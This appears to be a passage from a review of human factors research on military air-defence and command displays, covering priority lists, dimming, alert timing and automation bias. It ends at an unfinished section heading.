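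The expected value of displayed information (EVDI) is the expected result of what the operator would do after seeing an extra item, minus the expected result of what the operator would do without it. Both results include the cost of delay. In symbols:

EVDI(e) = Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | D, e) Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | F) u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(D + e)) − Σᵢ p(Aᵢ | D) Σⱼ p(Hⱼ | F) u(Aᵢ, Hⱼ, t(D))

D is the information already on the screen, e is the extra item, and F is all the data the computer has. Each Aᵢ is an action the operator can take, and each Hⱼ is a possible state of the world. p(Aᵢ | D) is the chance that the operator takes action Aᵢ after seeing D, and p(Hⱼ | F) is the chance of state Hⱼ given F. The function u gives the value of taking an action in a given state after the operator has spent time t on the display.

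For example, suppose the full data give a track a 10% chance of being hostile. With the current display, a hurried officer has a 60% chance of engaging it. If the screen also shows that the track is following a commercial air route, the chance of engaging falls to 20%. If a right action counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the expected value rises from 0.42 (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) to 0.74 (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), a gain of 0.32.

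Suppose the extra cue takes five seconds to read. If each second of delay subtracts 0.01 from the cue's value, the EVDI is 0.27 and the cue should be shown. If each second subtracts 0.10, the EVDI is −0.18, and the officer would do better without the cue even though it is true and relevant. On a realistic scale, shooting down an airliner would be far worse than a missed shot, which would make the cue more valuable.

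The formula requires a model of what the operator would do, and such models take a lot of work to build. Horvitz and Barry had expert trainers start from the full model of the engines and remove the distinctions that trainees don't yet know. For live monitoring, they preferred a simpler measure called the expected value of revealed information. It assumes that the operator is an expert who reasons exactly as the computer does but takes time to read.

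Horvitz and Barry suggest highlighting the top n items, where n depends on the amount of data and the urgency. Finding the best set takes a lot of computation, because twenty items can form over a million combinations, so one of their shortcuts is to value each item separately. This can go wrong when items overlap. If either of two cues would be enough to identify an airliner, removing only one changes nothing, so each gets a value of zero.

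A more serious problem for human oversight is that the formula values the operator's action using the computer's own probabilities. If the computer is wrong about a track, the formula gives a negative value to a cue that would lead the officer to disagree with the computer, and a display that follows the formula would hide that cue. Horvitz and Barry hoped to add estimates of where the model was incomplete and where a person was likely to know better. Their system let engineers call up anything it had left out. They report that engineers and trainees were enthusiastic, but don't report a controlled comparison of decisions made with and without the method.

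### The TADMUS trial

The US Navy ran such a comparison for its TADMUS display, in which a priority list was one of several windows. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested eight expert teams in a simulator of a ship's control room, focusing on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Each team went through four peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the TADMUS display added. The scenarios presented many tracks in a short time, and a significant number were hard to interpret. The researchers trained the teams on both arrangements and varied the order of the 32 runs.

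At set times, the researchers asked each team which tracks mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the new display named significantly more of the critical tracks early in the scenario and midway through it. The difference had largely disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical tracks had become obvious. The display's main benefit was therefore earlier recognition, which leaves the commander with more possible responses.

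Experts also scored the teams' actions against the rules of engagement. With the display, teams were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They were no more or less likely to warn tracks or illuminate them with radar. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would take these provocative steps later. Several experts said that warnings were a poor measure, because a commander who understands the situation well might reasonably hold back. They may be right, but then almost any number of warnings would be consistent with the display having worked.

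Officers exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the display. They also spoke less often to clarify a track's speed, altitude or radar signals, which the display showed, but just as often to clarify its location on the map, which the display did little to help with. This suggests that the officers were using the information on the screen. Observers who checked once a minute found them attending to the display 66% of the time, mostly to the windows about a single track.

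None of this shows how long the priority list should be. The teams had either the whole display or none of it, and Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the windows separately, so the gains could have come mainly from the graph of a track's altitude and range. Officers often asked for a list with more tracks and for the power to override its priorities. These are stated preferences, but the officers formed them after using the list under pressure.

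### Why the designers did not filter the data

The TADMUS designers had good reason to reduce how much information officers had to take in. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) estimates that an officer with full data would use about twelve variables to judge one aircraft. Five aircraft would mean about sixty values, many of them changing. In earlier tests, officers had confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

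But two or three of the twelve variables are rarely enough to identify an aircraft. Officers generally regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat. Many aircraft fly between those heights, where altitude is little help unless the officer can combine it with other cues. A filter that kept only the few "best" cues would often remove the ones officers need in doubtful cases.

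The designers therefore rearranged the data but kept all of it available. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, distinguish a command display, which tells the user what to do, from a status display, which shows the situation that calls for an action. An officer who sees only "engage" has to work out the reasons before giving the order. Andre and Wickens had earlier found that people understood the state of a system more accurately with status displays. Keeping the raw data available also let officers check the machine against the evidence, as they had said they wanted to do in the earlier interviews.

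One TADMUS window listed the evidence for and against the program's assessment of a track, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. For instance, to treat an aircraft as a threat, the officer might have to assume that it carried a weapon. The officer could send a friendly aircraft to check. The designers hoped that the evidence against the assessment would stop officers from holding on to their first impression.

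The priority list worked together with this evidence window. Hutchins and colleagues write that an officer could look down the list to check that no critical track had been forgotten, then open the evidence to see why the program had ranked a track so high. The list can be longer than anyone could study in full, because the officer uses it as a check and examines only a few entries closely. The evidence takes time to read, though, and officers in the trial found the window most helpful when the data conflicted and they had time available.

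### Dimming the less threatening tracks

A designer can also keep every track on the map but make some less conspicuous. *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a realistic simulated air-defence task. The users watched a crowded airspace and took defensive action against significant threats, while a program continually assessed the aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

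Dimming improved the timeliness of users' responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with an undimmed map. The benefit was greatest for threats near the edges of the display, where people are most likely to overlook them. All but two users preferred the dimmed version.

The program used rules of thumb, so its assessments could be wrong. Users were reasonably distrustful of it and spot-checked the aircraft it had dimmed. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats. This is reassuring, but it is indirect evidence about the effect of the program's mistakes. If the program rarely dims a real threat, users can miss the ones it does dim and their judgements can still look much the same overall.

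The threshold for dimming, like the length of a list, controls how many threats stand out. If the designer of the airfield display dims everything below 0.4, only the transport aircraft (0.33) fades. At 0.6, the light aircraft (0.47) fades too. In *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation*, Feher describes a Navy experiment that compared a medium and a high threshold, alongside a standard map.

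In *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays*, fifteen Air Force pilots searched faster and more accurately on a decluttered display, whether the designers dimmed the less important symbols, turned them into dots, shrank them or removed them. A search task measures how well people find a target, so it provides much less evidence about the harm of removing a symbol that the program wrongly classified as unimportant.

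*Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces* (Hallenberg and Palmgren, 2025), a master's thesis done with the Swedish defence company Saab, tested that drawback more directly. Every ten seconds, rings appeared around five of the 150 targets on a map, and participants had to click on all five. With the filter on, three of the five were large and bright, but the other two were as faint as the background targets. There was no working AI. The researchers chose the bright targets themselves and told participants to assume the AI was right.

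Six people took part, five of them with operational experience. They did the task by itself and while listening for repeats in a series of spoken letters. The repeats came one letter apart in the easier version and two apart in the harder one. Without the listening task, four of the six scored higher with the filter. With the easier version, three scored higher with the filter and three without it. With the harder version, four scored higher with the filter, one scored lower and one scored the same either way.

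The authors conclude that the filter helps under high workload, but six participants are too few to establish this. One did equally well with and without the filter, and if the filter made no difference, at least four of the other five would still do better with it about 19% of the time. Participants found almost all the bright targets, and missed none while doing a listening task. But they had more trouble spotting the faint ringed targets than ringed targets on the unfiltered map. Since every target counted equally, a participant's total could improve even as the program's omissions became harder to catch.

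Participants' sense of control also changed with the workload. When they had no second task, all six felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it. Under the heaviest load, their sense of control shifted clearly in the filter's favour. Operators may therefore feel most in control with the filter when they are busy and have the least attention left for what it has dimmed.

### Cues that follow the operator's gaze

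A system can highlight information only after the operator has missed it, instead of fixing in advance what stands out. In *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026), 25 students, most of them in military training, commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy with three drones while an eye-tracker followed their gaze. If a student did not notice an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the system showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box. If the student was already looking at the right place, it added nothing.

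The researchers scored each mission from 0 to 100, giving half the weight to the convoy's remaining health, 35% to completion time and 15% to reporting late strikes on enemy positions. Students scored significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without cues first. Those who started with the cues did about equally well both times.

Jei and colleagues suggest that the cues help people who already know the task. The results also fit another explanation, in which practice and the cues each add about ten points. Students who got the cues on their second mission would then gain about twenty points, and students who got them on their first would score about the same on both missions, because practice would make up for losing the cues. Only the second explanation implies that beginners benefit from the cues. A study in which each person uses only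 one version of the display would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption, and 88% of the students said they had not noticed them. The researchers see this lack of awareness as an advantage, since conspicuous warnings often annoy people. It is more worrying in a weapon system, because operators who don't know that the machine is directing their attention have no reason to check what they might be overlooking as a result.

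Marking fewer things may help by itself. Jei and colleagues describe an experiment by Frame and others (2022) on scenes from military intelligence. One aid highlighted every person and vehicle, and another highlighted only the elements that mattered, including less obvious ones such as gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid, which marked fewer things. But selective highlighting requires someone to know which elements matter, and in threat evaluation that is what the operator is trying to work out.

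Extra help can also take time to use. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett's *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* reports a laboratory task with quick judgements, in which targets were sometimes rare, as real attacks usually are. Automated advice made people better at telling targets from non-targets but less efficient once their response times were counted. In a 40-second engagement, the lost time might cancel out the gain in accuracy.

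### Hiding, dimming and ranking compared

The techniques differ most when the program is wrong. Suppose the light aircraft at the airfield, which scored 0.47, is carrying explosives. If the display hides every track below 0.5, the officer has no sign that the aircraft exists. If the display dims it, the officer can still see it approaching, though it is harder to notice than on an ordinary map. A ranked list includes the aircraft, which is third, only if the list has at least three lines, but the aircraft remains fully visible on the map either way.

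Hiding tracks also removes context. Morrison and colleagues took the officers' request for a longer list as a sign that officers judge each track against the tracks and events around it. For example, if the display hides five airliners, an officer can't see that another aircraft is following the same path.

People don't always look for hidden information, even when they can bring it back with a click. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared two ways of showing the uncertainty of information. Users understood the situation best with permanent labels, which they could read without hovering over anything. The study had few users, but the result is plausible because an operator has to suspect that something is missing before they will look for it.

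Dimming has the best experimental support of the three, since 27 experienced users responded sooner with it and hardly changed their judgements. Unlike dimming, a ranked list gives users an order in which to work. The four experienced operators who reviewed list designs for Hallenberg and Palmgren all wanted the highest priority at the top. They also wanted a bar showing how urgent each track was, since the order alone does not show that. Faded entries confused them, because fading could also mean that a target was no longer active.

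A display could combine these techniques by showing every track on a map, dimming the low-rated ones, and placing a short list beside the map. The officer could start quickly from the list and still find a threat that it had left out. None of these experiments compared this combination with a short list alone.

### No single number

None of these studies supports a single fixed list length. One of the Saab operators suggested always highlighting the five most important targets on the map, and the TADMUS officers wanted more tracks than their list contained. Neither study compared performance across lists of different lengths.

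Research on memory does not establish how many threats to show either. Horvitz and Barry cite the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can consider about five to nine separate items at once, and a later finding that the limit can drop to two when people are distracted. But these limits apply to what people can hold in mind, and an officer can reread a list on a screen without having remembered it.

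A designer could replace the invented numbers in the example by measuring how often a particular system puts the real threat in its top three or five and how long officers take to check an entry. The results might not hold under conditions that differ from the test. A system that puts the real threat in its top three 95% of the time against familiar aircraft may do worse against a new kind of drone, and the list would then need to be longer.

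The existing results are also hard to apply to real engagements. People clicking on ringed targets have to spot them quickly, but they don't have to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. The students in the convoy experiment had an average age of 22 and learned the simulation on the day of the experiment. Morrison and colleagues thought their display might help less experienced officers more than it helped their experts. The convoy experiment is a reason to doubt this, since the students who used the cues on their first mission showed no clear gain.

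An experiment can also miss a real effect because of the measures it uses. In *Selecting Measures to Evaluate Complex Sociotechnical Systems*, Crone (2013) changed the radar warning receiver, which alerts a crew to enemy radar, in a Black Hawk helicopter simulator. One pilot and one aircraft captain flew missions with and without the change. In an experiment with the current version of the receiver, none of the measures chosen by the usual method, which starts from a list of the crew's tasks, detected the change. Some measures drawn from an analysis of the whole working environment did. With only one crew, this is weak evidence about which method is better, but it is a reason for caution if a future trial finds no difference between showing three threats and showing seven.

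## Experiments on ranking updates and the timing of alerts

A priority list has to change as aircraft turn, climb and accelerate. An officer working from an outdated list may deal with the wrong track first, but if the order changes every second, the officer may click on the wrong line or repeatedly lose their place. Alerts involve a similar trade-off, because drawing attention to one track draws it away from the others. Researchers have often tested how people cope with interruptions, but experiments on lists that reorder themselves are much rarer. The case for any particular update interval therefore rests largely on arithmetic and on evidence from other kinds of display.

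### Sensor rate, scoring rate and display rate

"How often the list updates" can refer to three rates. Sensors report at one rate, a program recomputes the threat ratings at another, and the screen changes the displayed order at a third. The officer sees only the last of these update rates.

If a long-range radar reports every ten seconds, recomputing the ratings every second adds no new measurements. Between reports, the program can only project each aircraft along its last known course, so an aircraft that has just turned will seem to fly straight until the next report. A short-range radar may supply new data every second, but the designer can still choose to reorder the list less often. When both radars feed one list, one rating may use data nine seconds old while another uses data from the last second, and the order of the two tracks depends partly on which radar reported more recently.

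### Two tracks four seconds apart

Suppose a list sorted by time to arrival contains two aircraft, and the first stays 4 seconds ahead of the second. Each estimate of arrival time has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the errors are independent between aircraft and from one reading to the next.

The error in the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 seconds. The list shows the wrong order whenever this error outweighs the true gap of 4 seconds, which happens at about 29% of refreshes. The entries swap when a wrong order follows a right one or a right order follows a wrong one. If p is the chance of a wrong order, the chance of a swap at each refresh is:

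2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.29 × 0.71 ≈ 0.41

A list refreshed every second therefore swaps the two entries about 24 times a minute, although the gap between the aircraft never changes.

Averaging ten readings reduces the error in each estimate from 5 seconds to about 1.6, so the order is wrong at about 4% of refreshes. If the list also refreshes only every ten seconds, the entries swap about once every two minutes. The table compares this with other ways of running the same list.

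| Method | Swaps per minute | Share of time in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading, refreshed every second | 24 | 29% |
| Latest reading, refreshed every ten seconds | 2.4 | 29% |
| Average of the last ten readings, refreshed every second | 1.7 | 4% |
| Average of the last ten readings, refreshed every ten seconds | 0.4 | 4% |
| Latest reading, refreshed every second, swapping only if the lower track leads by more than ten seconds | 2.6 | 11% |

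Slowing the refresh makes the list change less often but no more accurate. The order is still wrong 29% of the time, and each wrong order now stays on the screen for at least ten seconds. Averaging makes the list more accurate, but real changes take longer to appear. If the second aircraft suddenly accelerates and will now arrive 4 seconds before the first, an average refreshed every second shows the new order after about six seconds, leaving noise aside, because by then most of the ten readings date from after the change. With a refresh every ten seconds, the delay is between about five and fifteen seconds. Fifteen seconds is more than a third of the time that RapidStriker's designers allow for a whole engagement, but it would make no difference to an analyst who reviews targets over an afternoon.

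Real errors are rarely independent from one second to the next, because tracking software usually smooths its data. The list would therefore change order less often than in the example, but a wrong order would last longer. A designer could measure both effects by replaying recorded tracks through the ranking program.

### Requiring a minimum gap

The last row of the table shows a different method, which keeps the existing order until the lower-ranked track leads by a set margin. Engineers call this hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to stop the boiler from switching constantly around 20. In the example, the margin reduces swaps about as much as refreshing every ten seconds does, with well under half the errors.

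*ParcoursVis* (Assor, Sereno and Fekete, 2025) applies the idea to a chart of the treatments that millions of patients have received. The software reads the records in batches and redraws the chart after each batch, with the most common treatments first. Two treatments could trade places repeatedly as their shares of patients shift between 19.9% and 20.1%. The software's "Hysteresis Sort" keeps them in their previous order unless the difference exceeds a threshold, by default about 1.9% of the patients in that part of the chart.

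In a list of three or more tracks, comparing only neighbours can leave a track below one that it outscores by more than the threshold for swapping. Suppose the threshold is 0.04 and the list shows threat ratings of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86, from top to bottom. Neither neighbouring pair differs by enough to swap, but the bottom track outscores the top one by 0.06. Assor and colleagues' program therefore keeps checking the whole list until no track sits above another that outscores it by more than the threshold.

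Assor and colleagues found that the method made the chart more stable, and the professionals who tried the software did not complain about the redrawing. But a chart of medical records stops changing once the program has read them all, whereas a threat list keeps changing as long as aircraft are moving. They also chose a threshold so small that viewers would hardly notice it. For a threat list, the threshold should depend on how large a difference would change what the officer does.

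A minimum gap makes the order depend on past rankings, a drawback that averaging lacks. At the airfield, the cruise missile scored 0.85 and the fighter-bomber 0.84. With a minimum gap of 0.02, whichever reached the top first would stay there, and two consoles switched on at different times could show different orders from the same data. An officer who assumes that the top track has the highest score would sometimes be wrong. Marking tracks within the gap as tied would avoid this.

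The advantage is that large changes still appear immediately. The transport aircraft outscored the light aircraft by 0.16 after turning towards the airfield, so it would move up the list at the next refresh.

### The map-filter study

An experiment with military drone operators is relevant to how often a ranking should be updated. The operators' maps carry a lot of information irrelevant to the current mission, and an automatic filter hides some of it. *Towards Enhancement of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Operators' Situation Awareness* (2020) compared two rates of updating this filter. Operators had better situation awareness and a lower workload at the higher rate.

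Zak, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020), in *GiCoMAF*, explain how the filter works. Thirteen professional drone operators flew a simulated 12-minute mission in support of a battalion fighting in a city. The simulation paused 88 times in all, and the operators rated the importance of individual map items and drew their area of interest. Zak and colleagues then trained one model to predict an item's importance and another to predict the area of interest.

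The filter combines the two predictions. It might keep an item that is neither important nor distracting on the map outside the area of interest, where the item could become useful later, but hide it inside that area, where it adds clutter. The operators' area of interest moves as the mission develops, so a filter that updates too slowly keeps showing items for the old area and hides items they now need. This may be why the higher update rate helped.

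A map filter, however, shows or hides items without ranking them. Each symbol's position depends on where the object is, so adding or removing one leaves the others in place. In a ranked list, a track that jumps from fifth place to first pushes four others down a line. The main drawback of fast updates to a list is that entries move while someone is reading them, and this hardly happens with a filter.

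The study is therefore good evidence that stale information harms operators, but weak evidence about how often a list should reorder. Because it compared only two rates, it also can't show at what point faster updates stop helping. An experiment on lists would need to keep the sensor data the same and vary only how often the order changes, then measure how quickly officers find the top threat and how often they select the wrong line.

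### Four ways to interrupt someone

An officer who looks at a steady list only occasionally may miss an important change. A well-timed alert can draw attention to it. In *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, McFarlane (2002) distinguishes four ways of choosing when to interrupt someone. In McFarlane's example, a person steers a drone while eight software agents look for events that could affect its mission.

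With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something makes the operator stop steering and deal with it at once. With negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has found something, and the operator decides whether and when to look. With mediated interruption, the agents report to another program, which controls when and how the message reaches the operator. With scheduled interruption, messages arrive only at agreed times, such as every 15 minutes.

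McFarlane tested four ways of interrupting people in an experiment with 36 participants, who played a computer game while a matching task interrupted them. Negotiated interruption was best overall, but immediate interruption was better when small delays in dealing with the interruption mattered a great deal.

That exception covers much of air defence. An officer with 40 seconds to act may have no time to postpone an alert about an incoming missile. But most alerts in a control room concern less urgent matters, such as a faulty radio or an unidentified aircraft far away, and for those McFarlane's result supports letting the officer choose when to respond. The best method probably varies from alert to alert within a single officer's shift.

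The other two methods have drawbacks in a weapon system. A 15-minute schedule would delay the average message by seven and a half minutes, which might suit an analyst but not an air-defence crew. McFarlane points out that a mediating program gives the operator another machine to supervise. If the program holds back an alert, the officer may not know the alert existed. Negotiation also has a drawback, because each announcement takes a moment to consider. McFarlane cites earlier work in which users sometimes preferred an immediate interruption to the effort of negotiating.

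### Alert management on Navy ships

McFarlane later led development of an alert manager for the US Navy's Aegis system, called Human Alerting and Interruption Logistics (HAIL). According to the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL), the Gulf War showed that alert overload was among the most serious operational problems with Aegis. McFarlane and Berger (2004) report in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology* that the operators responsible for identifying tracks in a 1996 exercise received an alert every 11.5 seconds on average.

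The existing system put alerts in a queue, and operators had to open each one to read it in full. Errors could add meaningless alerts that buried the important ones. If alerts arrive every second for 15 seconds and each takes five seconds to read, an operator who takes them in order will not open the last one until almost a minute after it arrives.

HAIL lists the alerts together so that the operator can pick out the most urgent. Pointing at an alert highlights its track on the map, and when the operator finishes with the alert, the program restores the map's earlier settings. Routine equipment reports go to a separate status board. Most of this is negotiated interruption, but diverting the equipment reports is mediation, because the program classifies them as not worth an interruption.

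McFarlane and Berger tested HAIL with 22 experienced operators and got usable data from 20. Each operator worked through one 35-minute scenario with the existing system and a similar one with HAIL. The researchers varied the order of the systems and the scenario used with each. The scenarios contained 240 to 260 tracks and included a surge of 10 to 15 seconds in which an alert arrived every second.

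Operators found and opened alerts sooner with HAIL during the surge, though McFarlane and Berger don't report by how much. The operators also felt more aware of the situation, but their scores on an objective test of awareness showed no statistically significant difference. This could be another case in which people's opinion of a display differs from their performance with it. Or HAIL may have improved awareness too little for a test of 20 people to detect.

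The operators used either all of HAIL or none of it, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit in the surge came from letting them choose among alerts or from sending them fewer. NRL credits HAIL with improving sailors' ability to work during high rates of interruption by 25 to 85%. Given McFarlane and Berger's result, a gain that large would be surprising for awareness in general, but it might be right for something narrower, such as the time taken to find an urgent alert. The Navy put HAIL to use, and Lockheed Martin (2008), which developed it, announced that the system had gone from the laboratory to the destroyer USS Sterett.

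### False alarms and lead time

Better handling of alerts doesn't help much if most of them are wrong. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, cite a 1997 study that found 86% of the alarms in a children's intensive care unit were false. They consider such a rate unacceptable on a battlefield, but say they have no firm data on how many unwanted alerts it takes to harm a soldier's performance or make the soldier turn them off.

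A detector that sounds accurate can produce a rate like this when real threats are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, and a program flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine or ten hostile tracks and about fifty harmless ones, so about 84% of its alerts will be false. If it flagged 1% of the harmless tracks instead of 5%, about half of its alerts would be false.

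Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms, but it shortens lead time, the time the officer has left to act when the alert arrives. At the airfield, an alert for any aircraft that could arrive within five minutes would flag all four tracks. An alert limited to those heading straight in would flag only the fighter-bomber and the cruise missile. If the transport then turned towards the airfield, the officer would have at most 180 seconds to act after the alert.

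Lead time can also mean advance notice of the interruption itself, such as a tone a few seconds before a message appears. McFarlane reports that Czerwinski and colleagues found such brief warnings useful in 1991. But Gillie and Broadbent found in 1989 that letting people review what they were doing before they handled an interruption did not necessarily help them resume it afterwards. Neither finding shows how long the notice should be. In an engagement, advance notice also reduces the time available to respond to the threat, so it makes more sense for routine messages.

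### Estimating what an alert is worth

Wilkins and colleagues tried to avoid unwanted alerts by having a program estimate the value of each one before issuing it. Their system monitored Army units as they carried out a plan. It compared the plan with reports of where friendly soldiers were and what sensors had detected, and alerted a commander when something threatened the plan or the soldiers.

They distinguish the value of information from the value of an alert. Information is valuable if it helps the commander make a decision, and has no value if the commander already knows it. The value of an alert also depends on how much the interruption would disrupt the commander's work. News of a minor delay may be useful, but not worth interrupting a commander who is dealing with an attack. Old information can also be worth an alert, for instance if the commander may have forgotten it and is about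 to need it.

The more disruptive an interruption is, the more likely a threat must be to justify an alert. Suppose noticing a real threat a minute sooner gains 100 points and interrupting a commander with little to do loses 5. An alert is then worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is above 5%. If the commander is in the middle of an engagement and the interruption loses 40 points, the chance has to be above 40%. A high rate of false alarms that is reasonable in a quiet period can therefore be harmful in a busy one.

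Wilkins and colleagues worked with military experts to write rules that sort alerts into four priority levels, rather than calculating such numbers. They argue that much of the knowledge about what matters exists only in experts' heads, and that precise figures from an inaccurate model would give false confidence. The highest priority level, "flash", is generally for threats to life, such as first contact with the enemy or a risk of friendly fire.

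Many of the rules prevent repetition. After an alert about an enemy force, the program withholds similar alerts about the same force for 90 seconds. For friendly units, the period is 120 seconds. The program issues another alert about a nearby enemy only if the threat has become significantly closer or stronger. After 12 minutes, an old alert no longer blocks a new one, because the commander may have forgotten it. Users can change all of these settings.

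The system was tested on a detailed simulation of a battle. In the last 90 minutes of the simulation, the system received more than 45,000 events and sent 73 alerts to the battalion commander's station, or one every 74 seconds. A company commander's station received 36 alerts and a platoon leader's received 7. The alerts appeared within two seconds of the information that triggered them, faster than the five seconds users had asked for. Experts judged that the system had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10% of the alerts, none of them flash alerts, should have been left out.

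This rate is much better than in the intensive care unit, but the two figures measure different things. A false alarm in the hospital was one that turned out to be wrong, while an unwanted alert in the Army simulation was one that the researchers and their experts, who read it without having to run a battle, thought had too little value. No commander had to make decisions with the system, so the test doesn't show whether the alerts came at good moments.

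The program also has almost no information about what the commander has noticed. The designers assumed that commanders know about anything in a recent alert, so the program holds back the next alert even if the commander was on the radio when the first one appeared and never read it. The program could instead start the 90 seconds only when the commander acknowledges the alert.

The settings suit ground forces but would be dangerous in air defence. The fighter-bomber in the airfield example flies 22.5 kilometres in 90 seconds, and a 40-second engagement would end before the program could repeat itself.

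### Noticing a change on a crowded display

Withholding a repeated alert does less harm if operators reliably notice changes for themselves. Fox, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, tested how well people notice changes on a simplified version of an Aegis display. Their 29 participants, who were not Aegis operators, watched two, four or six hostile tracks. About every 30 seconds, one track vanished for one to four seconds, as it might if an enemy jammed the radar. Participants pressed a pedal when a track disappeared and again when it came back.

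| Condition | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| Two hostile tracks | 96.5% |
| Four hostile tracks | 89.5% |
| Six hostile tracks | 78.3% |
| No friendly tracks on the display | 96.3% |
| Hundreds of friendly tracks on the display | 79.7% |

The share of errors rose about sixfold between two hostile tracks and six. Clutter may explain some of the increase, because the displays with more hostile tracks also had more friendly ones, from about 500 to nearly 1,000. Even so, six hostile tracks is not many for a real attack, and the participants knew exactly what kind of change to look for.

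Fox and colleagues also gave participants a second task, marking which quarters of the screen contained hostile tracks. This slowed their response to a disappearance or return from 0.70 to 1.08 seconds on average, but their accuracy hardly changed (88.0% with one task and 89.5% with two). Practice may have hidden some of the second task's effect, since everyone did the two tasks together in the last session.

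The experiment measures divided attention rather than recovery after an interruption, because the participants never had to look away. An officer who spends ten seconds reading an alert on another screen does not see a track vanish during that time, and afterwards has to compare the current picture with a remembered one. This may be harder in threat evaluation than in many other jobs, because an alert about one aircraft often interrupts an officer who is assessing another. McFarlane cites research in which people remembered less about an interrupted task the more it resembled the interruption.

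The evidence that cues speed recovery from an interruption is weak, since those in the convoy experiment did not significantly speed up students' first decision afterward. A short priority list could make recovery harder. If a track disappears from the list, it may have become less dangerous or the radar may have lost it, and the officer needs to know which.

### Measures from counter-drone work

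The most recent work on these problems concerns counter-drone systems, whose operators may have only tens of seconds to respond. In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) recommend alerts that reflect both how serious a threat would be and how confident the system is. A possible drone far from the site would appear as a small mark, while a confirmed one approaching a runway would be hard to miss. They also advise grouping alerts that arrive close together and limiting repeated alerts about the same track. They suggest a small timeline beside each track and a replay of the last 15 to 30 seconds for operators returning from an interruption.

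Grading alerts by confidence makes sense only if the confidence is well calibrated. If a learned classifier assigns a 95% probability to an armed drone being a bird, the alert will be faint when the operator most needs to notice it.

Doroftei and colleagues propose several measures for comparing interfaces. Time to acknowledge runs from the start of an alert until the operator acknowledges it, and time to verification runs until the operator has established whether the track is a threat. The two measures can rank operators differently. An operator who acknowledges an alert after two seconds and decides after thirty is faster on the first measure than one who acknowledges it after eight seconds and decides after twenty, but is slower at verification, which is the task that matters. Neither measure records whether the decision was right, so a trial that scored speed alone could favour operators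 who accept all of the machine's suggestions.

Another measure is the stability of the interface under load, which Doroftei and colleagues define as the number of tracks a system can handle before it responds slowly to the operator. The term is easy to misread, because a system could score well and still swap the top two entries on its list 24 times a minute. Doroftei and colleagues also advise keeping the labels of the top threats steady when the screen is busy, but testing this would require a separate count of how often the leading entries change places without a real change in the threat.

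Their recommendations draw on trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers, and they state that the measures distinguished between interfaces in those trials. They describe only general patterns, to protect the confidentiality of the companies and participants, and give no operator numbers, response times or comparisons of alert policies. The measures are therefore a sensible proposal for future experiments, and the advice about grouping and grading alerts still needs a published test with operators.

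## Experiments on whether operators notice a wrong recommendation

An operator who accepts every suggestion from a good machine will be fast and usually right, so human oversight matters when the machine ranks the wrong track first. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Most experiments on it use a scripted aid, a simulated decision aid whose correct and wrong outputs the experimenter fixed in advance. This lets the experimenter know which recommendations were wrong and give every participant the same ones. A few recent trials use working machine-learning systems, which make real errors, but researchers have mostly scored overall performance, which can hide how people did when the machine was wrong.

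### Accuracy when the list is wrong

Suppose an officer working alone picks the most dangerous track 80% of the time. The officer then gets a priority list, takes the top entry unchecked in some share of decisions, and decides as before in the rest. If a is that share and r is how often the top entry is right:

overall accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × 0.8

| Share of decisions taken unchecked | Accuracy when the list is right | Accuracy when the list is wrong | Overall, if the list is right 95% of the time | Overall, if the list is right 70% of the time |
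|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Nine in ten | 98% | 8% | 93.5% | 71% |

If the list is right 95% of the time and the officer's own judgment is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy rises as the officer checks fewer decisions. An officer who checks one decision in ten, however, corrects on average fewer than one of the five errors that the list makes in a hundred decisions, which a researcher who measured only overall accuracy would miss. A commander might still reasonably prefer the 93.5% accuracy of this arrangement to the 80% achieved when the officer checks every decision, but should not count on the officer's approval to stop a bad engagement.

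The example assumes that the list makes its mistakes on tracks of ordinary difficulty. If it tends to fail on tracks that are also hard for people, the officer will catch even fewer of its mistakes.

Rare errors are also hard to study because a participant who makes forty decisions with an aid that is right 95% of the time sees only about two mistakes. Experimenters therefore tend to use aids that are wrong far more often than an army would accept, and participants may learn to distrust the aids as a result.

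### Recommendations compared with information

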